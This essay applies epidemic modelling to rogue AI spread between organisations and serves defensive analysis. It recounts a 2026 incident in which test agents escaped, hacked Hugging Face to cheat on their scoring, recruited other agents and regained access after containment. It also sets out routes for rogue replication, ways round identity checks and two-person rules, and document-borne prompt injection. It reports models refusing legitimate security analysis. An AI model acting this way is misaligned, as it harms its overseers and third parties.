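The two models differ because hardening stops infection from any source in Bauch and Earn's model, while in Kunreuther and Heal's a hardened company can still be infected through its partners. There, a temporary subsidy could permanently tip a group of interdependent companies towards protection, and it might only need to reach a few of them. In Bauch and Earn's model, where owners free ride, coverage would fall again once the subsidy ended, so governments would need to subsidise hardening permanently, require it by law, or make it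 almost free.

### Automatic updates

Automatic updates require almost no effort from the owner. Thomas Duebendorfer and Stefan Frei compared four browsers in *Why Silent Updates Boost Security* (2009), using records from Google's servers. Three weeks after a new release, 97% of Chrome users had it, compared with 24% of Opera users. Chrome updated itself without asking, while Opera users had to reinstall the program. Coverage of 97% is enough to contain spread with an R0 of up to 33, while 24% is enough only for an R0 of up to 1.3.

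Browsers are easy to update because restarting one rarely stops a factory or a hospital. Automatic updates can also crash many computers at once. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. Releasing updates in stages limits the damage but leaves the last computers to be updated vulnerable for longer. An update service is also a hub, so it needs strong protection.

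### Duties on manufacturers

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act makes manufacturers responsible for the security of products with digital elements, including software and connected household devices. Under the law as adopted in 2024, they have had to report actively exploited flaws since 11 September 2026, with a first warning within 24 hours. Most other duties start on 11 December 2027. Manufacturers will then have to handle flaws for at least five years, or for the product's expected lifetime if that is shorter, and turn on automatic security updates by default where appropriate.

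It is too early to measure the law's effect on coverage. The law will work slowly because most of its duties cover only products that go on sale after that date, or that manufacturers substantially change. If owners replace an eighth of their devices each year, half the devices in use at the end of 2031 will still be older ones.

The length of support also limits how much coverage the law can achieve. If people keep devices for eight years and manufacturers support them for five, three eighths of devices will be out of support at any time. Coverage could then reach at most 63%, enough to contain an R0 of 2.7. Eight years of support would remove that limit.

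### Quarantine by internet providers

Internet providers can act even if the owner and the manufacturer do nothing. In *Cleaning Up the Internet of Evil Things* (2019), Orçun Çetin and colleagues studied 220 customers of one provider who had devices infected with Mirai, a worm that targets cameras, routers and similar equipment. The provider cut some customers off from most of the internet until they dealt with the infection, and 92% of them removed it within 14 days. Emails alone had no detectable effect. Without any notice, 58% to 74% of infections disappeared in the same period, probably because Mirai does not survive a restart.

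If infections end at a constant rate and 92% of them end within 14 days, a quarantined device stays infected for about 5.5 days on average, compared with 10 to 16 days without any notice. Quarantine would therefore cut R by about half to two thirds. The real reduction may be larger, because a quarantined device can infect few others while it waits for cleaning.

Only 5% of the customers who had removed Mirai caught it again within five months, so the gain lasted longer than cleaning alone would suggest. But the provider could identify infected customers because Mirai constantly searches the internet for new targets. An AI that attacked as rarely as Guan and colleagues' worm would be much harder to spot.

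## Spread between organisations

A rogue AI that has taken over one computer usually finds it easier to reach another in the same organisation than one elsewhere. Colleagues share logins, file servers and management tools, whereas two companies may share only email and a few suppliers. Frank Ball, Denis Mollison and Gianpaolo Scalia-Tomba analysed a similar pattern in 1997, for diseases that pass easily within a household and less easily between households. Their model treats the household as the host. If the host is an organisation instead,

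R between organisations = computers infected inside one organisation × other organisations each of those computers infects

Suppose an outbreak infects 20 computers inside a typical organisation, and each of them infects 0.1 other organisations on average. Each infected organisation then infects two others, so R is 2. Defenders can bring R down to 1 by hardening half of all organisations, or by dividing internal networks so that only 10 computers are infected in each. If fewer than 10 are infected, the spread between organisations is subcritical.

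### Containment inside an organisation

Small improvements inside organisations can greatly reduce the spread between them. If each infected computer infects 0.95 others in the same organisation, the outbreak there reaches 1/(1 − 0.95), or 20 computers. Lowering 0.95 to 0.9 cuts the total to 10, which reduces spread between organisations as much as fully hardening half of them. Hardening a random half of the computers in every organisation reduces it far more. An internal outbreak then averages about two computers, each of which infects 0.05 other organisations, so R between organisations falls to about 0.1.

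This works because R inside the organisation was already below 1. In a company with 1,000 computers and an internal R of 5, an outbreak that takes hold would still infect about 450 computers even if half were hardened, and R between organisations would stay well above 1. Dividing the network into sealed segments of nine computers would keep R between organisations at 0.9 or less.

Using the plain average can also understate R, because organisations differ in size. Suppose 99% of organisations would lose 10 computers each and 1% would lose 1,010 each. The average is still 20. But an AI that hits vulnerable computers at random is about 100 times as likely to enter each large organisation as each small one. The organisations it enters would lose 515 computers on average, so R would be about 52 instead of 2.

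### The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident

In the best-documented case of AI agents crossing from one organisation to another, agents that OpenAI was testing in July 2026 attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI was measuring the hacking skills of several models with some safeguards switched off, and many of the agents had tasks that were impossible to complete as instructed. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) conclude in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that the agents attacked mainly to learn how the test was scored, so that they could cheat. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation.

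The table combines their findings with OpenAI's technical report and Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026).

| Date in July | Event |
|---|---|
| 8 | Agents reach the internet from OpenAI's test environment |
| 11 | Agents first run commands on Hugging Face's computers |
| 12 | Many of the agents' runs end at once |
| 13 | Hugging Face cuts off the agents' access |
| 16 | Hugging Face announces the intrusion, without knowing whose AI was responsible |
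| 19 | A security alert leads OpenAI to investigate its own agents |
| 20 | OpenAI links them to the intrusion and begins containment |

Hugging Face doesn't give an exact time of detection, but it must have noticed the intrusion within about two days of the first commands, which was long enough for serious damage. According to OpenAI, the agents ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's data-processing workers, and went from controlling one worker to having administrator-level access across several groups of servers in under 13 hours. Most of this happened over a weekend. Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that serious ones reach a responder within minutes on any day of the week.

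OpenAI took much longer. The alert that led to the agents' discovery came 11 days after they reached the internet. OpenAI had missed earlier chances. On 27 June a monitoring tool flagged agents misusing the same internal software, but the staff on call advised that the test did not need to stop. On 17 July OpenAI, as a customer, asked Hugging Face whether the intrusion had affected OpenAI's data.

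Several things ended the attack on Hugging Face. Wijk and colleagues found that activity had already dropped on 12 July, when many runs ended, including those of all the main coordinators they had identified. They don't know why the runs ended, but had the runs continued, Hugging Face would have faced a larger attack on the day it responded. Hugging Face then removed the agents' access, rebuilt the affected servers and replaced stolen credentials. OpenAI stopped the test and shut down the internal research model that had driven most of the attack.

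Hugging Face's responders also lost some time because of the AI models they used. Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*, reports that Anthropic's Opus and Fable refused much of the analysis because of their safety rules. The team switched to GLM-5.2, which it could run itself, and finished in hours an analysis that it says would normally take days.

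### Whether the agents replicated

The agents' models kept running on OpenAI's computers and sent commands from there. As far as the published timeline shows, the agents did not install copies of themselves at Hugging Face. Small control programs did restart themselves on Hugging Face's servers, eleven of them according to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026), but these programs could not have planned an attack without the agents.

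OpenAI launched further batches of agents on 10 and 11 July, and many of them found the message board that earlier agents were using. Of 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90% joined it. Crawley and Tanaka therefore class the incident as recruitment of AI systems that were already running. The agents persuaded others to join, but OpenAI had launched those recruits and supplied the computing power.

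Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*, asks how the attack differs from the Morris worm of 1988, another experiment that escaped. The difference that matters for the epidemic threshold is that each computer the Morris worm infected could infect others by itself, so switching off the first one would not have stopped the worm. By contrast, switching off OpenAI's agents made everything they had left at Hugging Face harmless.

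However, some of what they left behind in OpenAI's own systems remained dangerous. On 19 July, agents running a different model found keys and code from the earlier attack and used them to regain administrator access. OpenAI had to remove this material as well as stop the agents.

### What the incident shows about R

If OpenAI is the first infected organisation, the number it infected depends on what counts as an infection. The number is one if only the deep intrusion at Hugging Face counts, and two if we add a customer of the cloud company Modal, whose rented server the agents took over and used as a base. OpenAI (2026) also says that agents used exposed logins to enter four accounts on four other services, and that they only read from two of these. Counting every account would bring the total to about five.

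None of these figures is an estimate of R. People studied this case because it spread, and a test in which agents escaped but infected nobody would have attracted less attention. The agents' goal was also only to pass a test, so a system that tried to spread might have gone much further.

Hugging Face's own record as a host is more useful, but it is a sample of one. The company is a hub that distributes AI models and software to many other organisations. The agents gained the ability to change some of its private code, but Hugging Face found no tampering with its public models or packages. If it infected no other organisation, that result would still have a 5% chance of occurring with an R of 19, assuming infected organisations have a constant chance of removal. Even if every infected organisation were expected to infect the same number of others, the result would have a 5% chance with an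 R of 3. Hugging Face was also infected for only about two days, so its record is weak evidence about an organisation that takes months to notice an infection.

The incident does provide two rough estimates of how long an organisation stays infected, about two days for the organisation under attack and at least 11 days for the one where the attack began. It also shows that agents could cross between organisations without step-by-step human direction. Forlini reports that most of the roughly 17,600 actions Hugging Face recovered had failed. A low success rate per attempt therefore did not stop an attacker that could try thousands of times in a few days.

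### Routes that need no break-in

A rogue AI could also get what it needs from organisations by paying or asking for it. In November 2024, METR analysed what it called rogue replication, in which AI agents earn money, for example through email fraud, and spend it on processors to run more copies of themselves. METR found no decisive barrier to this happening on a large scale. It estimated that a 5% share of one type of email fraud would bring in hundreds of millions of dollars a year, and thought shell companies could probably get round basic identity checks.

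That analysis relied on estimates and conversations with experts. Since then, models have become able to install working copies of themselves on computers they break into, but earning money has proved harder. Wiblin (2026) describes a test in which Claude Opus 4.7 had $5,000, four days of internet access and instructions to make as much money as possible. It earned nothing in any of the four runs. The test dates from the first half of 2026, and fraud may be easier for an AI than earning money legally.

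For copies that pay their way, R depends on money:

R = infected lifetime × (daily earnings − daily rent) / cost of starting another copy

Here the infected lifetime is how long a copy keeps its account. Suppose a copy earns $60 a day, pays $50 a day in rent and needs $100 to open an account and start another copy. If providers close its account after five days on average, R is 0.5. If it earned $120 a day, R would be 3.5. A modest improvement in skill could therefore take a population of paying copies from shrinking to growing rapidly.

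Identity checks by cloud providers are the obvious form of immunity, but they produce only weak herd immunity because a rogue AI can choose where to apply, like a worm that can skip hardened computers. If every provider rejected 90% of the AI's applications, and each application cost $100, starting a copy would cost $1,000 and the R of 3.5 would fall to 0.35. But if nine providers in ten check carefully and the tenth does not, the AI can rent from the tenth, and the others' checks protect nobody until that provider runs out of spare computers.

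Checks at sign-up also fail if the AI buys an account from somebody who has already passed them. Providers would need to notice that the user had changed, or payment companies would need to block suspicious payments. Exposed logins pose a similar problem and are free. In the July incident, one agent found 14 Hugging Face logins in public data and posted them where other agents could use them. Cancelling a leaked login stops every copy of the AI from using it.

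People can help an AI get round all these controls. Someone with a real passport can pass an identity check, sign a lease or plug in a computer on an AI's behalf, perhaps without knowing who the employer is. A company's staff can do more, but Wiblin notes that Anthropic and OpenAI require two people to approve access to a model's weights, so a rogue model would have to win over at least one other person or system.

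The value of a two-person rule depends on how often staff report strange requests. Suppose 1% of the people an AI approaches agree to help, 10% report the request and the rest do nothing. The chance that somebody agrees before anybody reports the request is about 9%. If the AI needs two people to agree, the chance is below 1%. If it needs only one but half of the people it approaches report the request, the chance is about 2%. People who think a request is ordinary work have no reason to report it, so the AI's chance of success would be much higher with requests that look harmless.

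Harmful instructions can also enter an organisation through ordinary documents. In simulations in *Share-Borne AI Virus*, such instructions passed through the assistants of up to eight different people in succession. The main version of the attack needed the assistants to send their documents to an outside service, so an organisation that strictly limited outgoing connections would block it.

| Route | What immunity would mean | What nobody has measured |
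|---|---|---|
| Rented computing | All providers check who their customers are | The share of a rogue AI's applications that checks would stop |
| Bought accounts and exposed logins | Providers spot a new user, payment companies block suspicious payments, and owners cancel leaked logins | How long an AI could keep such an account |
| Paid or persuaded people | Staff report unusual requests, and sensitive steps need two people | How many people would agree, and how many would report it |
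| Shared documents | Assistants reject hidden instructions or cannot contact outside services | How often infected documents would pass between real organisations |

Without these numbers, nobody can calculate a critical coverage for any of the four routes. Companies could measure some of the numbers fairly cheaply. For example, a provider could test its identity checks by submitting false applications, much as many companies already test their staff with fake phishing emails.

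### Harm without an epidemic

Staying below the epidemic threshold may be the wrong goal if a rogue AI can do great harm from a single organisation. A power company, a payments system or a company with a very large supply of computing power could be enough. Wiblin points out that AI companies are attractive targets for this reason, and a rogue model may start inside one. It might then not need to spread to other organisations.

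In May 2026, METR concluded from a study of four AI companies, summarised by Wiblin, that the companies' models could start small rogue deployments, meaning unauthorised copies running on company computers. Keeping one running through an investigation would be much harder. David Rein, who spent three weeks inside Anthropic looking for weaknesses, expected a misbehaving model to be caught within days or at most weeks. The July incident at OpenAI, at 11 days, fell within that range. By the end, agents had gained administrator control of a group of servers in OpenAI's research environment without needing to infect any more organisations. If copies cooperate, a group inside one company might also become large enough to grow.

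Even when R is below the epidemic threshold of 1, the AI can still be likely to infect a critical organisation. Suppose 1% of organisations are critical, R between organisations is 0.5, and there are 100 separate introductions. About 200 organisations are infected in all, and the chance that at least one is critical is 86%. If R were zero, so that only the first 100 were infected, the chance would still be 63%. If critical organisations were protected well enough to stop 95% of infections there, the chance would fall to about 10%, even with R at 0.5. These figures assume that the AI enters organisations at random. An AI that targeted critical organisations would be more likely to infect one, which would make protecting them even more important.

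Limiting spread can still determine whether people can shut the AI down. In July the models ran at one company, OpenAI, which had full authority over them. Even so, OpenAI reported that it had shut down most of the affected model family by 23 July, then found another version still running. It shut that version down on 29 July, nine days after tracing the intrusion to its own agents.

The more organisations have copies of the AI, the longer the last one takes to remove them. If each needs ten days on average, and none is reinfected, the last of 50 finishes after about 45 days and the last of 1,000 after about 75. Refusals are a bigger problem than delays. If each organisation has a 99% chance of cooperating, there is a 61% chance that all 50 do, but almost no chance that all 1,000 do.

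Keeping R below 1 limits the number of organisations the AI reaches, which gives people time to find every copy and leaves them fewer owners to persuade. This could prevent a catastrophe if the AI needs months to cause one, or more computing power than any one organisation has. It achieves little if the AI can cause a catastrophe from one data centre in a day.
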